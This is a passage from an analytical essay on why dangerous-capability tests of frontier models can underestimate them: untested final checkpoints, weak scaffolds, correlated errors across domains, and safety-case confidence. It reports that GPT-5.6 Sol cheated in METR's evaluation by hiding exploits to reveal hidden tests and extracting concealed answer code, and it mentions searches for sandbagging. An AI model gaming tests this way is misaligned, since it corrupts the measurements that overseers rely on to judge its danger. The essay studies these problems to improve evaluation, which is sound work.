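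OpenAI argued that its earlier results still applied to the released o1 because the changes after the near-final checkpoint were "incremental post-training improvements" on the same base model (the model produced by the first large-scale training run). These changes made o1 better at following formats and instructions. The argument is reasonable as far as knowledge is concerned, since teaching a model to keep to a format is unlikely to teach it how to grow a pathogen.

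Roon offered a different defence, arguing that these tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. Roon also said OpenAI was writing too many system cards to keep them all up to date. But understating a model's capability does more damage in a safety test than in an advertisement, because it can lead a developer to clear a dangerous model rather than just lose some publicity. Roon's defence works only if a somewhat better version of the model would also be below the threshold.

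In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticized OpenAI for releasing a card labelled "o1", meant to establish whether o1 was dangerous, with results from a substantially weaker model. He also thought the scores were too low to be credible even for the weaker checkpoint, which suggested that the testing had failed to bring out its full capabilities. The card did not cover o1 pro, the version that uses more computation. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results applied to the released models and had received no substantive answer two days later.

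Some of his details were wrong. He presumed that METR had tested the final o1, and he attributed the refusal results to an older checkpoint, although OpenAI attributes them to the 5 December release in its added section. His main objection concerned the tests of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's own record supports it. He did not claim that o1 was highly dangerous. He would have been surprised to see it reach High, though not to see it move from Low to Medium in further categories. He worried that the same mistakes could one day lead a developer to rate a High model as Medium.

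The hacking scores support his worry better than anything he wrote. OpenAI attributed o1's lower scores on these tasks largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. Instruction following was one of the two things OpenAI then improved between the near-final checkpoint and the release, but it kept the hacking scores from before the improvement.

The fault may not have affected o1's cyber rating. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low with the higher scores in the table, so the released o1 could have matched those scores and still been rated Low. A Medium rating would have required scores well above the preview's. Better instruction following alone seems unlikely to have produced them, but OpenAI published no hacking scores for the released model that would confirm this.

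METR's result is also harder to interpret than it first seems. METR could have reduced the spurious failures in its earlier checkpoint with more work on the scaffold, but OpenAI may have reduced some of them through later training in instruction following. If so, part of what looked like an elicitation shortfall in METR's test became a checkpoint shortfall at release.

### A score for a later version of o1

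OpenAI did publish a newer score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The near-final checkpoint solved 40.9% of them. The 17 December version solved 48.9%, according to OpenAI's announcement of o1 for developers (OpenAI, 2024).

If the near-final checkpoint and the released model were equally good, a gap of eight points on 500 problems would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons. OpenAI tested the checkpoint with a scaffold called Agentless, because o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. The announcement doesn't name a scaffold, but the method was probably the same, because both documents give 41.3% for o1-preview. However, OpenAI may have copied that figure from the older document.

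The eight points still can't be treated as the gap between the tested checkpoint and the release of 5 December, because they also cover changes made after that release. OpenAI describes the later version as a new post-trained version of the model it had released two weeks before. Neither document gives a SWE-bench score for the 5 December release, so any share of the eight points, from none to all, could have come after it.

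For the people who could use o1 by the end of December, the order makes little difference. OpenAI was moving ChatGPT to the newer version as well, and the card's results came from a checkpoint two versions behind it. The announcement describes the new version as "maintaining the frontier capabilities" that the card had evaluated, which is hard to square with a gain of eight points on one of the card's own tests. (A footnote in the card does warn that its contents don't apply to the 17 December model or to later updates.)

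Unlike the first release, the newer version also let customers connect it to outside software through function calling, a standard way for a model to request a tool, and set how long it should think. It used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for the same request, so an attacker could make more attempts for the same money.

### How much can change on the same base model?

OpenAI's assurance that the base model had stayed the same would be worth a lot if the base model determined most of a score. In 2024, METR published an experiment on versions of GPT-4 that gives a rough idea of how far it does. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, including programming, repairing servers, simple hacking, one machine-learning task and general questions, and allowed 500,000 tokens for each task. It then ran a series of agents on them:

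| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, with no post-training | Basic | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4, release of June 2023 | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4, release of June 2023 | METR's best | 38% (±6) |

The best scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and chose among them with a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings. This added only the eight points mentioned earlier, whereas OpenAI's post-training had added about 25, roughly as much as METR gained by moving its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Two versions of one base model can therefore differ as much as two generations of models, so sharing a base model is weak evidence that they have similar capabilities. OpenAI's defence of o1 depends mainly on whether the changes were really "incremental".

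The 25-point difference is far more than anyone should expect between a near-final checkpoint and a release. A base model has learnt only to continue text, so METR had to put an example of an agent at work into the prompt before GPT-4's base model could act as one. A near-final checkpoint has already been through most of its post-training and can follow instructions and use tools. The GPT-4 comparison also covers more development, from before any post-training to an update three months after the first public release. Only the last part of post-training separated o1's tested checkpoint from its release.

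METR gave two reasons why even the 25 points may be an overestimate. It had spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompts, so better prompting might have raised the 5%. It had also chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for agents at the time, and for some groups of tasks it had first checked that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates differences between models of about GPT-4's strength.

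On the other hand, the experiment is old, and a checkpoint taken some way before the end of training may lack more capability now than it would have in 2023. Post-training for GPT-4 mostly taught a finished base model to behave as an assistant. Since o1, developers have used large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and more of a model's final capability now comes from post-training. METR's results show that post-training can change a score a great deal, but evaluators can't use them to predict how much the last few weeks of it will add to a current model.

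### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attacks. It published results for an early checkpoint in April and for a newer one in May.

| | Checkpoint reported in April | Checkpoint reported in May |
|---|---|---|
| *The Last Ones* (attack on a corporate network) | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
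| *Cooling Tower* (attack on industrial control systems) | Never completed | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Token budget per attempt | 100 million | Up to 100 million |

The test conditions match as far as AISI describes them. It used the same 32-step exercise, ten attempts and the same maximum budget for both checkpoints, and neither report mentions a change of scaffold. AISI does not say what Anthropic changed between them.

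Success on *The Last Ones* doubled from 30% to 60%, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was better. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so this would take a lot of computing.

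*Cooling Tower* adds some evidence in the same direction. AISI doesn't give the number of attempts with the April checkpoint, but if there were ten, going from no successes to three has a two-sided p-value of about 0.21. Combining the two exercises gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, so a real improvement is plausible but not established. The ranges are only two exercises in a single domain, so they can't show whether the newer checkpoint had also improved in biology.

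AISI concluded that "later iterations of the same model can also meaningfully change" its estimates of what leading models can do. The warning is sensible, though a little stronger than these counts support. For an inability argument, the results for *Cooling Tower* matter more than those for *The Last Ones*. In April, a developer could have cited AISI to support the claim that the model couldn't complete the *Cooling Tower* attack. By May the claim was false, either because the model had improved or because the first checkpoint had failed by chance.

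According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic also rolled out the newer checkpoint to partners. AISI's April results had come from an older version than the one those partners were using.

### What developers disclose about the version they tested

OpenAI did much better with o3-mini, eight weeks after o1. It named the tested checkpoints in the system card from the start and ran nearly all its evaluations on the final model. The exceptions were the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, which used a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI again described the later changes as small, incremental updates on the same base model, and judged that the conclusions still held.

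The exceptions all depend on people. Software can repeat a benchmark on a new checkpoint overnight, but persuading the same volunteers and experts to start again takes much longer. One of the outside contests, in which the public tried to get past the model's refusals, began on 4 January, nearly four weeks before the release. Trials in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help would have the same problem, so biology may have more results from old checkpoints than domains that rely on automated tests.

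By 2026, some disclosures covered several versions of a model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of searching for sandbagging in its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from four snapshots: two partly trained ones, the final one, and a helpful-only one. Testing all four is better than testing only one, provided readers can tell which version produced each score.

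Unless otherwise specified, each result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, comes from the final snapshot with its safeguards in place. For the most serious risks, Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

| Model | Version behind most of the developer's dangerous-capability results | Role of earlier versions |
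|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Near-final checkpoint | All results under the Preparedness Framework |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Launched checkpoint | Red teaming and two persuasion studies |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Final snapshot, unless specified | Evidence of the trend during training |

The trend gives a rough estimate of *c* − *k*. Suppose three successive snapshots score 50, 53 and 56 on a test (invented numbers). An outside evaluator who tested the second would have reason to think that the release might score several points higher. A single snapshot gives no trend to extrapolate. The estimate can still be wrong if the last stage of training differs from earlier stages, as when a developer finishes with intensive work on tool use.

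Anthropic's default also has the drawback that, because of refusals, readers have to check which results come from a helpful-only version. For models that don't advance the frontier, Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, because it doesn't expect them to change the risk assessment. It then relies more on comparison with a stronger model. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field.

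Developers keep training models after release, which also complicates comparisons between models. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model acts as a maths tutor, and a user tries to trick it into giving an answer that its instructions tell it to withhold. GPT-4o resisted in 33% of cases in the o1 system card and in 62% in the o3-mini system card less than two months later. OpenAI had trained it in the meantime to prioritise such instructions. The test measures obedience rather than dangerous capability, but a name like "GPT-4o" can evidently refer to more than one set of weights.

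OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the scores OpenAI publishes at a launch belong to the versions it evaluated at the time, and that the scores it later gives for the same models as comparisons may come from newer versions. Anyone arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one therefore has to specify which version of the old model they mean. If developers have since improved the old model, the comparison could make the new one look like a smaller step than it was.

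The Astra card also has a dated log of changes. On 22 September, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, because it had configured the test wrongly. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", Astra-powered agents that run continuously. OpenAI describes them as built on existing capabilities, so the model may not have changed. But an always-on agent has far more time and many more chances to act than a model that answers one request, so short test runs could miss what it can do even if they used the released model's exact weights.

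## How far the shortfall is the same in every domain

Two more weeks of post-training, or a week spent repairing a scaffold, might raise a model's scores in biology, cyber and AI research by similar amounts, or it might raise only one of them. The best reason to expect similar gains is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

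Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how closely models' benchmark scores move together. The method takes a table of models and their scores on several benchmarks, and finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, that sum (the first component) would account for about a twelfth of the variation, plus a little by chance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found that it accounted for 79% across 96 configurations of recent models, each a model at one reasoning setting. The twelve benchmarks ranged from academic questions to samples of paid professional work, and every pair was positively correlated.

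Other studies put one factor's share between about half and 90%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, got 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, probably partly because its collection also covers vision tests and tasks in which the model operates a computer.

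Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for two benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for two of different kinds. A coding test therefore predicts how models rank in maths almost as well as another maths test does.

Developers already use this pattern. The Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer shows that a new model scores below an older one it has already judged safe. These assessments often use general tests of maths, science and problem-solving, because scores on them correlate with performance in specialised fields. The Forum warns that two models with similar general scores can still differ in a narrow skill that matters for a particular threat. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks was designed to test a hazard domain.

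### From many models to the checkpoints of one

These studies compare different models, often released years apart, and Krakauer points out that this inflates the correlations because later models are better at everything than early ones. A survey of children aged four to fourteen would similarly find that height and vocabulary rise together, but children don't learn new words because they grow taller.

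Zhu tried to control for release date by removing the part of each score that it predicts. The main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was small enough that the drop could be due to chance. Krakauer instead compared periods, finding that on four benchmarks the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer treats this result as provisional, which is appropriate with only four models in the later group. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, again from few models. Cyber tests and written biology tests draw on roughly these two skills, respectively.

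A simple calculation shows why the common factor could matter much less among checkpoints. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to the domain, and the two vary independently (the numbers are invented). Across a leaderboard, the general part has a standard deviation of 20 points and the specific part 10. The general part's share of the variation is then:

20² / (20² + 10²) = 80%

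Checkpoints from the last month of training differ much less in general capability, so the standard deviation of the general part might be only 3 points. If the specific part also has a standard deviation of 3 points, the general part accounts for 50% of the variance. If the developer spent the month on programming data and the specific part has a standard deviation of 6 points, the general part accounts for 20%. All three cases could produce the same leaderboard.

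The common factor in benchmark scores is some evidence about checkpoint shortfalls but almost none about elicitation shortfalls. Zhu's scores come from a single operator that runs every model in the same test software. If that software lowered every model's score by ten points on every task that uses tools, the correlations would not change, because subtracting a constant from a set of scores doesn't affect how they correlate.

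Scores from successive stages of one model are better evidence, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained a small reasoning model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning:

| Test | After example answers | After better-and-worse pairs | Final model |
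|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

An evaluator who tested the earliest of these checkpoints would have underestimated the final model on all four tests, by between 0.4 points in science and 7.4 in programming. An evaluator who tested the middle checkpoint would have underestimated its general knowledge by three points and overestimated its maths by three. Differences of two or three points may be noise, but the table still gives little evidence that one correction would fit every test.

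### What training on code does for biology

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Those versions could already follow instructions, so the comparison resembles late post-training more than METR's old comparison with GPT-4's base model does. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11.1 points on maths and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on medical, legal, financial and other knowledge tasks.

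Because those models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. The copy trained on code got significantly worse at knowledge tasks. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at maths, so training may carry over more easily in one direction than the other.

These results fit the expectation that programming practice late in training helps with cyber tasks and AI research more than with a written biology exam, but the split may be less clean in frontier models. The models Hu and colleagues studied had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had trained on a narrow range of problems, whereas large developers train on many subjects at once. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that science scores rose after training in other fields,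 as maths and code scores did, and that training on all the fields together worked at least as well as training on one.

Even related skills don't always improve together. Hu and colleagues found that maths training helped with code, but *Can One Domain Help Others* (2025) found that it often made coding worse. The second paper also suggests that training on code can make a model format its answers so rigidly that graders fail to extract them on other tasks. That failure would be spurious, and evaluators would have to find and fix it again for the new checkpoint.

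Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so any improvement raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them. In the deep world, a late change to a model would affect every hazard domain, but in the contingent world it would affect only those the developer had worked on. Epoch AI also found a weak second component that favours agentic tasks over vision and the hardest maths. Anthropic's Claude models did well on this component, which Epoch AI takes as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding.

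Safety training also makes the shortfall differ between domains, because it lowers scores mainly in biology and cyber. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers. On one set of requests, the rate fell from 39% for the base model to 3.9% for the final version that answers directly and 7.6% for the final version that reasons first, although training on better and worse answers raised the rate in both versions. These figures measure willingness rather than capability, but a test that counts refusals as failures could score a late checkpoint below an earlier, less capable one.

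### Domains and causes compared

The table below combines these findings with the measurements from earlier sections. "Strong" means the cause changed a score a lot in at least one test, "weak" means it changed a score little, and "unknown" means nobody has published a usable measurement or the counts are too small. Biology has two rows because the type of test seems to matter as much as the subject.

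| Domain | Scaffold | Sampling | Fine-tuning | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, written questions | Weak: no tool calls to go wrong | Weak for longer answers: medical scores levelled off early | Strong: gpt-oss gained a lot, mostly from losing its refusals and from browsing | Weak: no gain on knowledge tasks in Hu and colleagues |
| Biology, tasks with tools | Unknown: SecureBio saw tool errors in GPT-5.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
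| Cyber | Strong: GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% | Strong: some tasks needed more than 10 million tokens | Weak: gpt-oss gained little | Unknown: too few attempts with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Autonomous AI research | Strong: o1-preview needed its own scaffold | Weak: modest gains beyond 5 million tokens | Unknown | Strong on software problems: a later o1 gained eight points |

Most ratings are based on one or two models, some of them old. Several are based on substitutes for the real domain, with medical conversations used in place of biology and software problems in place of AI research. Six of the sixteen cells are unknown, including the whole row for biology tasks with tools.

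No cause has a strong effect in every domain. Elicitation shortfalls can differ between domains in size but not in direction, because better elicitation may add nothing but never makes a model less capable. Limited scaffolding, sampling and fine-tuning can therefore only lead testers to underestimate capability, though by how much is an open question. Testing an early checkpoint can lead to either an underestimate or an overestimate.

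The pattern also depends on how evaluators test each domain. As more biology tests give the model tools, elicitation shortfalls in different domains may become more similar.

### Errors that raise scores

A model may have seen a test's questions or solutions in training. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. Published question sets are most at risk, while a simulated network that evaluators have kept private is much safer. METR asks evaluators to collect specific evidence before they exclude a high-scoring task on these grounds. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss inconvenient successes as memorised. The evidence could be that the model quotes an existing solution word for word, or that it writes a working program in one go where the task normally takes debugging.

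Proxy tasks can be easier than causing the real harm. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes bottleneck assessments, which test one skill that experts think attackers lack, from threat simulations, in which people attempt a long sequence of steps with and without the model. If novices fail to make a pathogen because they can't do the practical laboratory work, a high score on written questions overstates the danger. A bottleneck assessment can also understate the danger if the experts choose a skill that attackers could do without. Threat simulations don't depend on that choice, but they need more people and time, so a short testing window pushes evaluators towards the easier proxies.

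Correcting for spurious failures can also overstate a model's capability. If evaluators count every spuriously failed run as a success, as METR's guidelines allow, they credit the model for some runs that would have failed even after the cause of the spurious failure was fixed.

Cheating has produced the largest known uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to one task to reveal the hidden tests. In another task it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate. The estimate depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

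| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure.

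The lowest figure is the easiest to misuse as evidence that a model is unable to do something. When a model cheats on a task, the run does not show whether it could have done the task honestly, so marking the run as a failure may replace an overestimate with an underestimate. Finding a way to expose hidden tests also takes some skill, though one closer to hacking than to the software work METR was trying to measure. A run that counts as a failure in software may therefore be mild evidence of hacking capability.

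METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable use of the common factor, but it helps only if the other benchmarks don't have the same faults. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), and METR had no robust time horizon to support that lower rating.

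### Whether the errors cancel

With both kinds of error, a released model's capability *c* is the measured score *m* plus the total shortfall *s*, minus the inflation *i*:

*c* = *m* + *s* − *i*

The errors cancel only if the shortfall *s* and the inflation *i* are equal, and nothing makes them equal. Suppose a model scores 40 against a danger threshold of 60, and its testers think the shortfall is between 5 and 20 points. They would put its capability between 45 and 60. If they also think cheating or memorised answers may have inflated the score by up to 15 points, the range becomes 30 to 60. An argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability depends on the top of the range, which still reaches the threshold.

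Inflation helps the developer only when testers can show that it was at least a certain size. If they read the transcripts and find that cheating added at least 8 points, the top of the range falls to 52. Finding this out takes hours of reading that a short testing window rules out, and the testers also have to check whether the model could have earned those points without cheating.

The two errors often affect different tests as well. A model may score too high on a public set of biology questions because it has seen the answers, and too low on a long cyber exercise because it ran out of tokens. The average of the two scores might be about right, but an inability argument requires the model to be below the threshold for each domain. A developer that relied on the average could therefore release a model that is above the threshold in cyber.

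## What a shared bias does to an argument built from several test results

A developer that tests five domains gets five scores, and a shared bias can make all five too low. How much this matters depends on how the developer combines the scores.

### A known bias and an uncertain one

The measured score in a domain *d* is:

*m*(*d*) = *c*(*d*) − *e*(*d*) − *v*(*d*) + *ε*(*d*)

As before, *c* is the released model's true capability. The elicitation shortfall is *e*, the checkpoint shortfall is *v*, and *ε* is random error.

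Suppose evaluators retest several older models with plenty of time and the released versions, and find that the original rushed tests scored them 10 points too low on average in every domain. They can then add 10 points to each new score made under the same conditions. A common bias of known size does no harm once someone has corrected it, but it does a lot if nobody does. Take a model that scores 40 against a danger threshold of 60, and suppose the other errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Without a bias, there is about an 8% chance that the model is really at or above the threshold. With an uncorrected bias of 10 points, the chance is 24%. (Both figures ignore any other evidence about the model.)

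Correcting for the average still leaves some uncertainty, because one campaign may fall short by 3 points and the next by 25, and testers don't know which kind they have just run. Since the same campaign produced all the scores, this uncertainty makes their errors correlated. Suppose the common error and the random error in each domain both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The average error over *D* domains then has a standard deviation of:

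√(100 + 100/*D*)

The typical error of the average is 14.1 points for one domain and 11.0 for five, and it never falls below 10 however many domains the evaluators add. If the errors were independent, averaging five domains would have reduced it to 6.3. An inability argument shouldn't rely on an average, but people do pool scores to judge a model's general strength, and they will be too sure of the result if they treat the errors as independent.

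The correlation also means that retesting one domain can improve the estimates for others. In this example, the errors in any two domains have a correlation of 0.5. If a more thorough cyber test shows that the first score was 20 points too low, the best estimate for biology rises by 10 points without a biology retest. The new estimate is still rough, with a standard deviation of about 12 points. It also depends on the assumption that the common error is the same size in every domain, which the evidence on scaffolds, sampling and checkpoints doesn't support.

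### Missing three dangerous capabilities at once

Suppose a model really does have dangerous capabilities in biology, cyber and AI research. One testing campaign in five is weak, and misses each capability with probability 0.8. The other campaigns miss each with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented too.) The overall chance of missing any particular capability is:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

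The chance of missing all three is:

0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 10.3%

If the misses were independent and each had the same 24% chance, testers would miss all three only 1.4% of the time (0.24³). The full comparison is:

| Capabilities missed | With a shared cause | With independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| One | 21.4% | 41.6% |
| Two | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| All three | 10.3% | 1.4% |

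The average number of misses is the same in both columns, but the shared cause concentrates them in the weak campaigns, so more of the other campaigns have none. Testers therefore miss at least one capability 41.5% of the time with a shared cause, compared with 56.1% if the misses are independent.

A single miss is enough to make an inability argument false, and the shared cause makes at least one miss less likely. But it also makes testers about seven times as likely to miss all three capabilities. The developer then gets no warning and releases the model without special safeguards in any domain. If testers catch even one capability, the developer learns that the model is dangerous, can add safeguards in that domain, and has a reason to look again at the other two.

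A shared cause also affects what the developer should do if someone discovers a miss after release. In this example, discovering a miss in the biology test raises the chance that the campaign was weak from 20% to 67%, and the chance that testers also missed the cyber capability from 24% to 57%. If misses were independent, the chance for cyber would stay at 24%. If testers turn out to have missed both capabilities, the chance that they missed the third is 76%.

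### Confidence in five subclaims

Safety cases often present their main claim as either true or false, but in practice this is often not possible (Barrett, Fox et al., *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025). A developer can instead attach a probability to each subclaim. Suppose it is 95% confident in each of five subclaims, one per domain. If the subclaims are independent, its confidence that all five are true should be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

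The developer can put bounds on the confidence that all five subclaims are true without knowing how they depend on each other. It can't be higher than the confidence in the weakest subclaim, which is 95% here, and it reaches that bound if the subclaims are always true or false together. It can't be lower than 100% minus the sum of the doubts, which is 100% − 5 × 5% = 75%, and it falls that low if no two subclaims are ever false together.

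| Confidence in each of five subclaims | Confidence in all five, if independent | Range under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 75% to 95% |
| 85% | 44% | 25% to 85% |

Assuming that the subclaims are independent gives an overall confidence near the bottom of the possible range. A common cause makes the subclaims more likely to be false together, which raises the probability that all of them are true. A developer that multiplies five correct confidence levels is therefore being slightly cautious.

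The 95% figures themselves are a bigger problem. Suppose they are right for a good campaign, but there is a one-in-five chance that the campaign was weak, in which case each subclaim has only a 45% chance of being true. Confidence in each subclaim should then be:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%

If the subclaims are independent once the quality of the campaign is known, confidence in all five should be:

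0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.45⁵ = 62%

A developer that overlooked the possibility of a weak campaign would have calculated 77%. If it had corrected each subclaim to 85% but still treated them as independent, it would have got 44%, which is too low. The 77% is therefore too high only because the developer was overconfident in each subclaim, and the correlation between the subclaims offsets part of that error.

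Even without a shared bias, a long list of subclaims is demanding. To be at least 95% confident in all five under any form of dependence, a developer needs to be 99% confident in each. Each subclaim also has its own assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list three for tests of an existing model:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the dangerous task.
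- The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's capability.

If these three premises are independent, a developer needs to be about 98% confident in each to be 95% confident in the subclaim. A virologist could defend the first two for biology without knowing anything about cyber. The third depends partly on the testing window and scaffold that all the domains share, so doubt about either should lower confidence in all five subclaims.

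### Several tests of the same capability

Engineers usually treat shared causes of failure as harmful because they usually study backups. If either of two pumps can cool a reactor, cooling fails only when both pumps fail, so anything that makes them fail together defeats the purpose of having two. An aircraft once crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

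An inability argument that covers several domains fails if any of its subclaims is false. For a fixed number of false subclaims, more of these arguments hold when the false subclaims are concentrated in a few of them, as they tend to be when errors are correlated. Within one domain, though, developers often rely on backups, such as a second test or a second team. Correlation does harm there because a developer may take one low score as confirmation of another when the same bias lowered both.

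Suppose two teams test the same cyber capability, and each has a 24% chance of missing it. If they work under separate conditions, both will miss it 5.8% of the time. If they share the testing window and scaffold from the earlier example, both will miss it 13.6% of the time. The second test still reduces the chance of missing the capability, but by much less than readers might expect from seeing two teams named in the report.

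Engineers have modelled this problem for decades. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, was an early example. The simplest approach is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a share *β* of each component's failures comes from a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains, that cause makes every component in the group fail at once. If each component fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all *n* fail is approximately:

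*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)^*n*

PTC's version leaves out the second term, which is usually tiny. Suppose each pump fails 1% of the time and a tenth of its failures have a common cause. Two pumps then fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. Adding a third pump lowers the chance that all of them fail together only to about 0.10%, because the common cause would disable the third pump too.

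An early checkpoint can have the same effect on tests within a domain. If the developer adds a dangerous skill only in the last weeks of training, every team that received the earlier checkpoint will miss it, and giving that checkpoint to more teams won't help. A faulty scaffold usually has a less absolute effect, because it makes failure more likely on every task that uses tools but some tasks still succeed.

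Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model for this second kind of cause. They were studying a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system goes by a majority vote of the results. For each input, let *θ* be the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on it. If *p* is the average failure rate over all inputs, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is:

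*p*² + the variance of *θ*

The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is picked at random and both coins are tossed under it, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent. The coins are connected only by the conditions of the toss. Similarly, two teams that never speak to each other can fail on the same difficult input.

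The formula also works for tests if weak and good campaigns replace difficult and easy inputs. In the earlier example, *θ* is 0.8 in a weak campaign and 0.1 in a good one. The variance of *θ* is 7.8%, and adding *p*², which is 5.8%, gives the 13.6% chance that both cyber teams miss the capability.

The variance can matter far more than it does in the coin example. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and most of those failures are on a small set of difficult inputs. Two programs would fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee assumed the distribution behind these numbers because they had almost no data on how difficulty varies. Nobody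 seems to have measured the equivalent for testing campaigns either.

They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programmers would get an input wrong, a vote among more programs is more likely to be wrong on it. Evaluators would have the same problem if they settled disagreements between scaffolds by majority vote. When most scaffolds fail to bring out a capability, adding more of them makes the wrong verdict more likely. Taking the highest valid result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend for measuring maximum capability, avoids this.

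Using different methods reduces shared bias. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written with different methods, and finds that such programs are less likely to fail together. A second cyber team therefore adds more if it has its own scaffold, a larger token budget or a later checkpoint. A second team with the same set-up mainly reduces random error.

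*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual programs more reliable but may also make them more alike. Similarly, when evaluators share scaffold repairs, each team's test gets better, but any fault that survives is more likely to be in all of them. With only a few days to test, sharing repairs still seems worthwhile, because one working scaffold is more useful than two that are broken in different ways.

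### When a low score casts doubt on the test

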